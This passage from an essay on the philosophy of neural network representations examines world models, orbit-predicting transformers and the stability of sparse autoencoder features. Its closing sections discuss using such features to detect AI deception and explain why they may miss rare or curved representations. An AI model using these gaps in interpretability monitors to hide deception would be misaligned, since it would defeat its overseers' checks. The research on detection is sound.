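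Similarity scores depend entirely on correlations of this kind. If two networks both grouped badly lit horses with dogs, the shared error would raise their score. Newman's objection to structural realism raises a similar difficulty, since a pattern of relations does not determine which things stand in those relations. The researchers supply some of the missing information by pairing each picture with its caption, but that pairing is outside the networks.

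Landau and Keren look for an answer in theories that say what a state represents depends on its function. If an animal's state evolved because it helped the animal deal with dogs, then it represents dogs, even when a horse triggers it by mistake. Networks did not evolve, but the philosopher Nicholas Shea allows that learning can also give states a function. On this view, researchers have to find out what a network does with a representation as well as what the representation resembles.

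An experiment by Usama and Chang illustrates the difference. They trained a simple classifier to predict from one model's internal numbers whether that model would answer correctly. The same classifier predicted other models' success 66% of the time, slightly better than the 63% from always guessing the more common outcome. But when they removed the information the classifier relied on, the models changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of their answers. The models shared some information but apparently made little use of it.

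Landau and Keren's objection refutes the claim that similarity alone shows that networks represent reality. It matters less to whether real divisions exist. If networks with little in common all group the dolphin photographs together, something must explain that, even if none of their states is strictly about dolphins.

### Shared human data or a shared world

Human influence, rather than a Platonic reality, could explain the convergence. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, accept that separately trained networks share much structure but deny that it must belong to a fundamental level of reality. It could come from the methods that produce the lists of numbers, from the way human brains process information, or from conditions on Earth. People wrote the captions and chose what to photograph and how to frame it. Huh and colleagues themselves point out that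 researchers often try to make AI systems resemble people, which could lead to agreement even if other kinds of intelligence are possible.

Some of the evidence that Ramidi and Scharp review is harder to explain in this way. In one study, chemically similar molecules tended to have similar descriptions of their smell, such as "citrus" or "woody", and a program could predict the descriptions from chemical properties much better than chance. In another, recordings from human and macaque brains showed similar patterns for the same 92 pictures, although macaques don't learn from captions. But both studies involve primate senses. A stronger test would compare networks trained on different kinds of measurement of the same molecules or materials, because the training would not use human descriptions.

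In *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure*, Bangachev, Bresler and Polyanskiy (2026) offer an account that suits realists better. They suggest that each object has a few attributes from a very long list, and that a network represents the object roughly as a weighted sum of those attributes. The weights vary between networks, but the object's attributes stay the same. Objects that share many attributes will therefore be neighbours in any good network, though the distances between them will vary. This would explain why neighbours are more consistent across networks than distances are.

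They support the account with sparse autoencoders, small networks that rewrite a representation as a sum of a few features. These features often matched across networks better than the original representations did. They also found that networks that process text differ less in how they represent common words than rare ones. The difference shrank roughly in proportion to one over the square root of a word's frequency, as random sampling error does, so a word four times as common would have about half the difference. A realist could conclude that more data would remove some of the remaining difference. But all the networks in this test learned from human writing, so they could be converging on how people use words.

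The account also assumes a particular list of attributes. By Watanabe's theorem, if every possible attribute counts, any two objects share as many attributes as any other two, so networks can represent the same objects as neighbours only if they give most attributes little or no weight. Human interests probably explain part of this selection, since people photograph dolphins far more often than barnacles. But those interests don't determine whether the dolphins in the photographs have fins, or whether animals with fins usually live in water.

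## Whether a network that predicts well has learned the true laws

Two networks may both group dolphins with other animals that have fins without either having learned anything about how animals work. Similarly, a single network may predict well without having learned the true laws behind its data. The no-miracles argument would treat its accuracy as a sign that it has found those laws, and researchers can check this in simple worlds whose laws they already know. They call what the network has learned about its surroundings a world model, but the term has at least two meanings. It can mean a representation of the current state of the world, such as the position of the pieces on a board, or a model that predicts what will happen next (*MetaOthello*, 2026).

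### A theorem about agents with many goals

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent that can reach a wide enough range of goals must contain a predictive model of its environment. They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can always see which state it is in, and that it can get from any state to any other. They also assume that the probability that an action in one state leads to a particular next state never changes.

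A goal is a series of steps to complete in order, such as going to the kitchen and then turning on the dishwasher, or a choice between several such series. An agent has a failure rate of δ if it reaches every goal of up to n steps with at least 1 − δ times the highest probability any agent could achieve.

Someone who only watches what the agent chooses can work out the probabilities. Suppose a stiff door opens on 30% of pushes. A robot that turns left succeeds if the door opens at most r times in 20 pushes, and a robot that turns right succeeds if it opens more than r times. When r is 5, the chance of at most 5 openings is 42%, so a good robot turns right. When r is 6, the chance of at most 6 openings is 61%, so it turns left. The switch at 6 implies the door opens on about 6 pushes in 20, or 30%.

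An imperfect robot may switch a little too early or too late. Richens and colleagues proved that the estimate P̂ still satisfies

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

| Steps in the longest goals (n) | Failure rate (δ) | Largest possible error for the door |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 0.098 |
| 500 | 10% | 0.031 |
| 5,000 | 90% | 0.029 |

So even an agent that does only a tenth as well as the best possible one must contain an accurate model if its goals are long enough. Rare events are an exception. If something happens 1% of the time, the agent in the first row can be off by up to about 0.02, so it need not know that the event can happen at all.

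The theorem also doesn't cover agents whose goals concern only the immediate result of their next action. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to work, but not how likely it is. Richens and colleagues proved that this agent can choose perfectly without its choices revealing anything about the probabilities.

They tested the method in a random world with 20 states and 5 actions. Their agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption about competence, but the method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error. That error shrank roughly in proportion to 1/√n. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random and to agents that cannot see the whole state.

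### What the theorem leaves open

The theorem does not determine which categories the agent uses. The researcher supplies the list of states and defines every goal in terms of them. If someone relabelled the states and translated the goals to match, the method would recover the same probabilities under the new labels. Richens and colleagues also point out that their method recovers how the environment behaves, which may differ from the model the agent uses to choose its actions. The agent's choices contain enough information to build a world model, but the agent may not use that information to plan.

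A network's categories can differ from a researcher's, as an example from the board game Othello shows. One player plays black and the other plays white. Researchers trained a network on lists of moves, then used probes, simple programs that try to read some quantity from a network's representations. According to *How High Is 0.6?* (2026), a probe limited to weighted sums identified squares as black, white or empty with 75% accuracy, and as mine, theirs or empty with 99% accuracy. Anyone who knows whose turn it is can translate between these schemes, but the network's scheme suits its task better because the rules for a legal move are the same for both players.

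How people state the goals matters too. In Cifuentes's version, an agent that sees exactly the same thing in every state must still know the probabilities, because its goals concern the real states. If its goals concerned only what it observes, it could be optimal without knowing the underlying world, just as a machine whose only goal is to see diamonds doesn't need real ones.

The theorem also doesn't require the agent to know every causal relation. Suppose a switch and a lamp always change in the same time step. An agent can learn from the probabilities that they change together, but not which controls the other. It can reach all its goals without knowing this, as long as nobody cuts the wire. Richens and a colleague had already proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have a causal model. Adapting to new environments therefore requires more knowledge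 than pursuing new goals in the same one.

### A network trained on orbits

In the seventeenth century Johannes Kepler worked out that planets move in ellipses, with the Sun at one focus. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to tides and falling apples:

F = G m₁m₂ / r²

Here F is the force between two bodies, m₁ and m₂ are their masses, r is the distance between them, and G is a constant. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues asked whether a network that can predict orbits as well as Kepler did has also learned Newton's law.

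They trained a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems to predict each planet's next position. The network had 109 million adjustable weights. Its predictions for new solar systems had an R² above 0.9999, where R² is the share of the variation that the predictions account for and 1 is perfect.

To find out what the network had learned, Vafa and colleagues developed a test called an inductive bias probe. Inductive bias is a learner's tendency to extrapolate in some ways and not others. The test has five steps:

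1. Choose the state on which the true laws depend. For orbits, this consists of the masses, relative positions and relative velocities.
2. Make up a small dataset in which the answers depend only on that state.
3. Train a copy of the network on this dataset, and record what it predicts for new inputs.
4. Repeat this with many other made-up datasets. For orbits there were 100, each with 100 examples.
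5. Check whether the copies make similar predictions for inputs with similar states and different predictions for inputs with different states. Compare the results with those of a simple model that receives the true state.

Infinitely many rules fit any small dataset, as Goodman's emerald example shows, so the copies' predictions depend on what the network already treats as similar. The orbit network did badly because its copies often gave nearly the same answer for two orbits with very different states, and quite different answers for two with almost the same state.

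Vafa and colleagues also trained the network to predict forces. After training on 1% of the true forces in our solar system, it predicted the rest poorly. They then trained it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program to search for the formula that best fitted its predictions. Five samples of solar systems produced five different formulas. One was cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which does not depend on distance, and another was sin(r + 8569.2 + 1/m₁). The same search recovered Newton's law every time when it used predictions from a model that was given the true state.

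These formulas are probably not laws that the network follows. A search program always returns its best formula, even if no simple one fits well, so the results are better evidence that the network had no single law of force than that it had five strange laws.

The force on a planet is also hard to infer from its path, because a heavy planet and a light one follow nearly the same path around a star even though the force on the heavy one is greater. Vafa and colleagues allowed for this by giving the network two true force values from each test orbit. They also trained another network on pairs of bodies with similar masses, whose motions depend on both masses. That network did no better, and the formula that best fit its predicted forces was m₁/eʳ.

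They found something similar in Othello. They scored transformers from 0 to 1 on treating identical boards alike and on treating different boards differently. A transformer trained on the game scored 0.70 on the first test and 0.62 on the second, while an untrained one scored 0.71 and 0.84. When they trained networks to reconstruct the board, the networks often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the right set of legal moves. The networks seemed to group boards by which moves were legal, since that was all they had needed to predict. An animal that tracks payoffs likewise merges states whose differences never affect it.

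### Kepler's ellipses or Newton's forces

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause of the failure in the network's setup and found three problems.

The first was that Vafa and colleagues had divided each axis into 7,000 bins and given each bin an arbitrary code, rather than giving the network positions as numbers. At the start of training, neighbouring bins were therefore no more alike than distant ones, and the trained network had only partly learned which bins were close together. The best weighted sum of its codes matched the true coordinates with an R² of 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clumps. A network can hardly learn a law about distance without accurate distances. In a simpler experiment with waves, Liu and colleagues found a relation implying that ten times as many bins need about 14 times as much data for an equally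 good map.

Giving the network ordinary coordinates solves this but causes another problem. To forecast an orbit, a network uses each prediction as an input for the next, so small errors build up. Simulated planets soon crashed into the star or flew away. Liu and colleagues added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with errors. It then forecast better than the best network with bins, whatever the amount of data.

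Even so, the network did not represent forces precisely until Liu and colleagues limited how far back it could look. According to Newton, a planet's next position depends only on its last two, if the time step Δt is short:

next ≈ 2 × current − previous − (GM/r³) × current × Δt²

Here M is the mass of the star, which is at the origin. In a circular orbit with a radius of 1, GM = 1 and Δt = 0.2, if the planet was at (0.980, −0.199) and is now at (1, 0), the formula puts it next at (0.980, 0.199), which is correct to three decimal places.

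Liu and colleagues trained networks with access to different numbers of past positions, then used probes to search them for the forces and for the quantities that describe the shape and direction of the ellipse.

| Positions the network can use | R² for forces | R² for the ellipse | Long forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.999 | About 0.9 | Less accurate |
| 100 | About 0.9 | 0.998 | More accurate |

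A network given 100 past positions of a planet seems to fit an ellipse to them and extend it, as Kepler might have done, whereas one given only two seems to calculate a force, as Newton would. The second network represented forces more precisely but made worse long-range forecasts, because an ellipse fitted to many points is less sensitive to noise.

A transformer can represent gravitational force if its setup suits the problem, and the necessary changes to the setup contain little information about gravity itself. But Liu and colleagues chose a limit of two positions because they already knew the form of Newton's law, and they admit that their probes can find only quantities that someone thinks to look for. Their simulated stars all had the same mass, so the force per unit of mass depended only on the planet's position. They did not repeat the inductive bias probe, and a network may not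 use a quantity when extrapolating to new tasks even if a probe can detect it.

*JEPA-Anything* (2026) gives further evidence that networks can pick up Kepler's regularities without physical labels. It describes a network trained on simulated orbits. Kepler's third law implies that an orbit's frequency is proportional to its size to the power −3/2, and the network's internal frequencies followed this law with an exponent of −1.4991. This is less impressive than it sounds, because any accurate forecast of an orbit has to repeat at the orbit's own frequency.

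Liu concludes in *Transformers don't learn Newton's laws?* that "world models are not unique". For example, people can predict where a ball will land by continuing its curve, without solving Newton's equations. Liu expects a network trained on more varied tasks to be more likely to learn Newton's laws, because those laws also cover chaotic motion, which no simple curve fits.

### Prediction and transfer

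The orbit network does not contradict the theorem of Richens and colleagues. It had no goals and had learned only one task. It also predicted the next state of its world very accurately, which is what Richens and colleagues mean by having a world model. Vafa and colleagues also required the network to rely on the true state when it learns something new.

Later experiments tested how much added physics and more varied tasks help. In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) trained a transformer of almost the same size on orbits, again with 7,000 bins. They also trained it to predict each planet's angular momentum, which stays constant because a planet moves faster when it is closer to its star. This improved the forecasts, although the network did not use its angular momentum predictions to make them.

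Christou and colleagues also trained networks to forecast a pendulum's motion for 20 seconds from two images. A network that repeatedly predicted its own representation of the next image had a typical error of about 50 degrees. Another network, which learned an energy function and calculated the motion from it, had an error of about 13 degrees, but it had also been given the true accelerations during training. They warn that when physical quantities can be read more accurately from a network, its long forecasts are not always better.

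In *Studying the Effects of Task Diversity Using Small Mathematical Worlds*, Meng, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on 1 to 16 tasks about whole numbers, such as addition and multiplication. They then measured how well a probe could read properties that the networks never had to predict. The probe's R² rose from 0.20 with one task to 0.37 with 16. For a similar set of tasks about orderings of a list, it rose from 0.21 to 0.30, but an untrained network already scored 0.22.

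Learning a new task depended on which tasks a network already knew. Meng and colleagues gave networks 20 examples of subtracting one from a number.

| Earlier training | Correct answers after 20 examples |
|---|---|
| None | 0% |
| Four tasks, without adding one | 0.3% |
| Eight tasks, including adding one | 72% |
| The same eight without adding one | 17% |
| Sixteen tasks, including adding one | 21% |

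The network with 16 tasks trained less on each one, since all the networks trained for the same number of steps. Doubling its training raised its score to 36%, still well below 72%. *Can Vision Language Models Learn Intuitive Physics from Interaction?* (2026) reports a similar limit for models that process both images and text. Models trained on one task with stacked blocks did not reliably succeed at related tasks, though some learning carried over when two tasks depended on the same quantity, such as how far the top block was off-centre.

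A network can predict accurately within the range of its training data without learning the deepest available law, and a shallower description may even predict better. The network does need to learn some real regularity, such as the elliptical orbits of planets. But if another star passes close to a planet, the planet's path is no longer an ellipse. A network that only continues ellipses will then fail, while one that calculates forces could add the pull of the second star.

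Successful transfer to new tasks is better evidence of true structure than accurate prediction alone, but only for structure that those tasks depend on. Newton's law of gravitation transfers to a wide range of problems, yet Mercury's orbit turns by 43 arcseconds per century more than the law predicts. General relativity accounts for the difference without treating gravity as a force.

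## Whether a network's internal features are found or chosen

Liu and colleagues found forces and ellipses inside their networks because they knew what to look for. Researchers who study language models rarely know this in advance. Many use sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's representations as sums of a few features from a large list. The researchers then try to work out what each feature stands for.

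Whether features are found or chosen is a question about the network's categories, not the world's. A linguist can correctly report that the sailors' word "fish" covers dolphins, whether or not it should. Likewise, a network could have one definite set of categories even if it sorts the world badly. But if many lists of features describe the network equally well, researchers are partly choosing the features they report.

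### From a representation to a list of features

Researchers first hoped that each neuron, which supplies one number in a representation, would stand for one concept, but a neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. A popular explanation is that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by giving each concept its own direction in the space of possible representations. A space with 768 dimensions has room for far more than 768 directions if they only have to be nearly at right angles to one another.

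A sparse autoencoder searches for these directions. Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, give the general form. In a common version, the autoencoder takes a representation x and calculates a strength for each feature i:

fᵢ = max(0, wᵢ · x + bᵢ)

Here wᵢ is a list of weights as long as x, the dot means multiplying matching numbers and adding up the results, and bᵢ is a constant. Most strengths come out as zero. The autoencoder then builds a copy of x by adding up the features' directions d₁, d₂ and so on, each multiplied by its strength, plus a constant c:

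x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + c

Training adjusts all these numbers to reduce the loss

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁ + f₂ + …)

The first term is the squared distance between the representation and its copy. The second is a penalty that keeps most features switched off, and the researcher sets its size, λ. Some newer versions have no penalty and keep only the k strongest features. Afterwards, a person or a language model reads the passages that activate a feature and describes the feature.

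Suppose a network represents a blue square as (1, 1), the sum of a "blue" direction (1, 0) and a "square" direction (0, 1). An autoencoder could use those two features, each with a strength of 1. It could also use a single "blue square" feature with the direction (0.71, 0.71) and a strength of 1.41. Both options reproduce (1, 1) exactly, but if λ is 0.1, the penalty is 0.20 for the two features and 0.14 for the single one. For three colours and three shapes, an autoencoder with room for only six features may learn the colours and shapes separately, while one with room for nine may learn every combination. The loss is lower with the nine combinations even if the network itself always handles colour and shape separately.

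### The hope for a complete list

Bereska and Gavves (2024), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, define features as the fundamental units of a network's representations, which cannot be split into simpler factors. Leask and colleagues call a set of units canonical if the set is unique and complete and its units are indivisible. A canonical set would be the network's own ontology, and the belief that one exists is a kind of unique realism about networks. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, recall that some researchers had hoped to list every feature in a model and use the list to check, for example, that the model would never lie.

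Researchers had already noticed that a feature in a short list often splits into several in a longer one. A feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as text, split into one for letters, one for digits and one for encoded text. Leask and colleagues investigated this with eight autoencoders for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. The autoencoders' lists ranged from 768 to 98,304 features.

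The researchers first tested whether short lists are complete, using a method they call stitching. They added a feature from a longer list to a shorter one and checked whether the copies became more accurate. If they did, the shorter list had been missing information. If the copies became worse, the feature duplicated something already there, and the researchers could swap it in for its counterparts. Of the 1,536 features in the second-shortest list, 657 had no close counterpart in the shortest. One of these was for the phrase "make sure". In passages that activated it, the shorter list's error rose by 0.59, compared with 0.29 for the longer list. The shorter list had therefore missed some concepts entirely and described others coarsely.

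Leask and colleagues tested whether the features in long lists are indivisible by training a second autoencoder on the directions of 49,152 features from the first. It rewrote each direction as a sum of about four simpler ones. The parts of a feature for Albert Einstein included scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E. Given descriptions of a feature's parts, a language model picked the right feature out of five 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing.

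These results are strong evidence against the idea that a longer list is simply a more complete version of a shorter one. They are weaker evidence that the Einstein feature isn't real. Copper atoms have parts too, yet copper is a standard example of a natural kind. The simpler directions also accounted for only 55% of the variation among the original ones, so much of the Einstein feature may not come from its parts.

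### Two runs on the same data

Paulo and Belrose compared two autoencoders for part of Llama 3 8B, a language model with 8 billion weights. Both autoencoders had about 131,000 features and saw the same data, and they differed only in the random numbers with which training started. The researchers paired the features one to one so that the pairs were as similar as possible on average. Only 30% of the features had a close match in the other run.

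In a much smaller model, with lists of about 33,000 features, 42% matched. Even with nine runs, about 35% of the features in a typical run appeared in none of the others. Longer training increased the overlap, but longer lists reduced it.

Some of the unmatched features were meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description predicted very well when it would be active. The other run had no similar feature. Paulo and Belrose concluded that a list of features is a "pragmatically useful decomposition" and not a complete inventory of what the model uses. They attributed the differences between runs to the shape of the loss function, which has many low points. The starting numbers determine which one training reaches.

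### What recurs when features do not

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders for one layer of GPT-2 and counted how often each feature reappeared in the other runs. They called a feature stable if it reappeared in at least 95% of those runs, and unstable if it reappeared in at most 5%. About 52% of features were stable and 10% were unstable.

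Gerasimov and colleagues removed some stable features from the copies and measured how much worse GPT-2 became at predicting the next word. They then did the same with four times as many unstable features, because unstable features are active less often. Removing the stable features worsened GPT-2's predictions much more. Descriptions of unstable features tended to be about word fragments, capital letters or punctuation, while those of stable features were more often about phrases, grammatical roles and broader meanings.

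The unstable features also followed a pattern. As a group, they occupied fewer dimensions than the stable ones, and the region they occupied in one run closely matched the region in other runs. Similarly, two surveyors can describe every point in the same flat field without sharing any directions, if one measures distances north and east and the other northeast and southeast.

To see whether this could explain the instability, Gerasimov and colleagues made artificial data from 100 known features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost every time, but a feature they learned for the plane reappeared in only about a quarter of runs. The 20 features were still real, since the researchers had put them there. A realist can therefore say that a network has a unique list of features and that this method cannot recover all of it, but then needs some other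 evidence that the list exists.

How often features recur also depends on how the researcher limits their number.

| How the autoencoder limits active features | Average number active | Variation the copies capture | Stable features | Unstable features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty on total strength | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| Learned threshold for each feature | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| Only the 64 strongest | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

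The most stable method here makes the least accurate copies, but greater stability doesn't always reduce accuracy. Gerasimov and colleagues collected the most frequent features from several runs, trained them a little further, and got a more stable list that was about as accurate as an ordinary one.

Stability is a better test of a feature than a convincing description. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a version of GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing, many features still had descriptions that predicted their activity well, but hardly any reappeared from one training run to the next. Stability can rule out only chance, however. If the loss always favours "blue square" over "blue" and "square", every run may produce the same nine combinations because of the researchers' loss function.

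### Curves instead of directions

All these studies assume that a feature is a direction. The interpretability company Goodfire questions this assumption in *The World Inside Neural Networks* (2026). Language models arrange the months in a loop, for example, with January next to December and February.

If the loop is a circle with a radius of 1, the point halfway along a straight line between December and February is 0.87 from the centre, fairly close to January. The point halfway between January and July is the centre, which is equally far from all twelve months and represents none of them. Moving the representation in a straight line from January to July would take it through a region that the network never uses.

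Goodfire tested this kind of effect on a network that predicts images of a car in a valley. The representations of the car's positions formed a curved string. When the researchers moved a representation along the string, the car in the predicted image moved smoothly up and down the hill. When they moved the representation in a straight line instead, the image became garbled or the car jumped to a different place.

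An autoencoder can split a curve into features whose descriptions don't reveal what the curve represents. Goodfire found a curve in a language model that arranges words by how well they rhyme with "-ore", from "door" through "car" to "wire". An autoencoder divided it among 23 features, with descriptions such as words beginning with "Hor", statistical correlation, and the sides of triangles.

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways for an autoencoder to represent a curve. It can use a small group of features whose sums cover the whole curve, or many features that each cover one stretch. They conclude that researchers should look for groups of features that belong together, since a single feature rarely reveals the curve.

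If a concept is a loop, two autoencoders can divide it at different points and both describe it accurately, which offers another explanation for why runs disagree. Similarly, some people start spring on 1 March and others at the equinox, because the cycle of the year is real but people choose where to divide it.

### Whether useful features must be real

Despite these results, some philosophers and researchers defend a realist view of features. In *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), Ayonrinde and Jaburi compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists cannot see but posit to explain what they do see. They believe a network's internal calculations already contain an explanation of its behaviour. A researcher's explanation is faithful if its intermediate steps, and not only its final output, match the network's.

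They support this by adapting Putnam's no-miracles argument to features, arguing that if researchers can use a feature to predict and change a network's behaviour, it would be a strange coincidence if the feature matched nothing in the network.

Fresnel's equation remained useful after physicists abandoned the ether, which suggests a limit to this argument. If two different lists of features both help researchers predict a network's behaviour, their success supports what the lists have in common. That could be a stable feature, a region that recurs across runs or a curve, but not necessarily every direction in either list. Ayonrinde and Jaburi also admit that using an autoencoder assumes that features are directions and that few are active at once, so the method is not neutral.

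Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy*, reject the search for a "One True Decomposition". A biologist can explain an animal by its organs, cells or molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. They argue that a feature splitting into several in a longer list is a problem only for people who assume that one level must be correct. They think researchers should judge a decomposition by how well it helps them understand causes, predict behaviour and intervene.

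This is a good reply to the findings about short and long lists, since "base64" and "digits in base64" can both be real categories at different levels. It is less convincing about Paulo and Belrose's two runs, which used lists of the same length and so did not obviously describe different levels. To explain those runs, the pluralist must also argue that one region or curve can support several equally accurate lists. Williams and colleagues also distinguish the internal activity that carries a representation from what it represents, so two runs could pick out different activity that represents the same concepts.

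Pluralism still rules out some lists, because interventions that use a list's categories should fail if nothing in the network matches those categories. Pluralist realists and pragmatists could both accept Williams and colleagues' advice, but only the realists would say that a successful list describes something that was in the network before anyone chose a purpose.

### The demand for causal evidence

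A feature can help reproduce a network's internal activity accurately without playing any part in the network's calculations. *Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on causality in interpretability, sorts claims into three levels taken from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. Suppose a feature seems to stand for refusing a harmful request.

At the first level, researchers observe that the feature is active when the model refuses. At the second, they change the feature's strength and see whether the model refuses more or less often. At the third, they take one harmful request that the model obeyed and ask whether the model would have refused it if the feature had been stronger. Evidence at one level does not establish a claim at the next. An autoencoder's accurate copies and convincing descriptions are evidence only at the first level.

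Joshi and colleagues reviewed 186 claims about the internal workings of models in 50 papers. Readers could take the wording of about half the claims to mean more than the evidence supported. For example, "this is the circuit for refusal" suggests that no other part of the network could produce refusals, but an experiment that changes only one part cannot show this.

Even causal evidence may fit several explanations. If every cheerful text in a dataset is about holidays and every gloomy one is about work, no experiment limited to those texts can distinguish a "cheerful" feature from a "holiday" feature. Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if only one value of it fits the evidence. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) treats identifiability as a precondition for realist claims. Preferring simpler explanations can narrow the options, but sometimes more than one remains.

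Joshi and colleagues argue that a tool's success on a test is reassuring only if it will continue elsewhere. This is their reply to a pragmatist, who might say that researchers should stop asking which features are real and simply test whether their tools do useful jobs. Classifiers built on autoencoder features have failed when the kind of text changed, and someone who knows only that a tool worked can't foresee such failures. Joshi and colleagues don't require a single true list of features, but they think researchers need to know which alternatives their evidence has excluded. The precision required may depend on the task, since steering a model may need less than editing one fact in it.

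### Detecting a concept and ruling one out

The dispute matters in practice to people who want to know whether a model is deceiving its users. A feature that is active in known cases of deception and inactive in honest answers could serve as an alarm, even if it is divisible, unstable or not part of the network's own ontology. People who rely on the alarm can count how often it misses deception or goes off by mistake, but they have to repeat this test when conditions change.

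A claim that the model has no representation of deception is much harder to support.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| This feature can detect deception | Tests on deceptive and honest answers like those it will meet in use |
| This feature helps to cause deception | Experiments that change the feature and nothing else relevant |
| The model does not represent deception | A complete list of features, with correct descriptions, that matches the model |

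*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) discusses a researcher who finds no "deception circuits" in an interpretable copy of a model. The researcher can conclude only that the mechanism did not turn up in the copy, because the model may work differently even if the two produce the same outputs. In one experiment the paper describes, researchers replaced parts of every layer of an 18-layer language model with sums of features, using a relative of the sparse autoencoder. The altered model's top prediction for the next word matched the original's only about half the time, so the features had left out much of what the model was doing.

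More runs would help in some cases. If a feature turns up in half of all runs, the chance that ten independent runs all miss it is about 0.1%. If it turns up in 5% of runs, that chance is about 60%. But if the model represents deception as a curve, even a hundred runs might not help, because each might break the curve into pieces that nobody recognises.

Stable features carry most of the information that GPT-2 uses for its predictions, but an important concept may still not be a stable feature. Gerasimov and colleagues measured importance as an average over ordinary text, and a feature that matters only in one rare situation would hardly affect that average. Rare features are also the most likely to disappear between runs. This is a serious gap if the features involved in deception are also rare.

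Another approach is to change the model so that its features are easier to recover. Some researchers have trained a language model together with its autoencoder and forced the features' directions to be nearly perpendicular to one another. Barez and colleagues report that this gives each representation a unique set of features that training can reliably find. But those features describe the altered model, so someone who wants to rule out deception in the original would still have to show that the two models work the same way.
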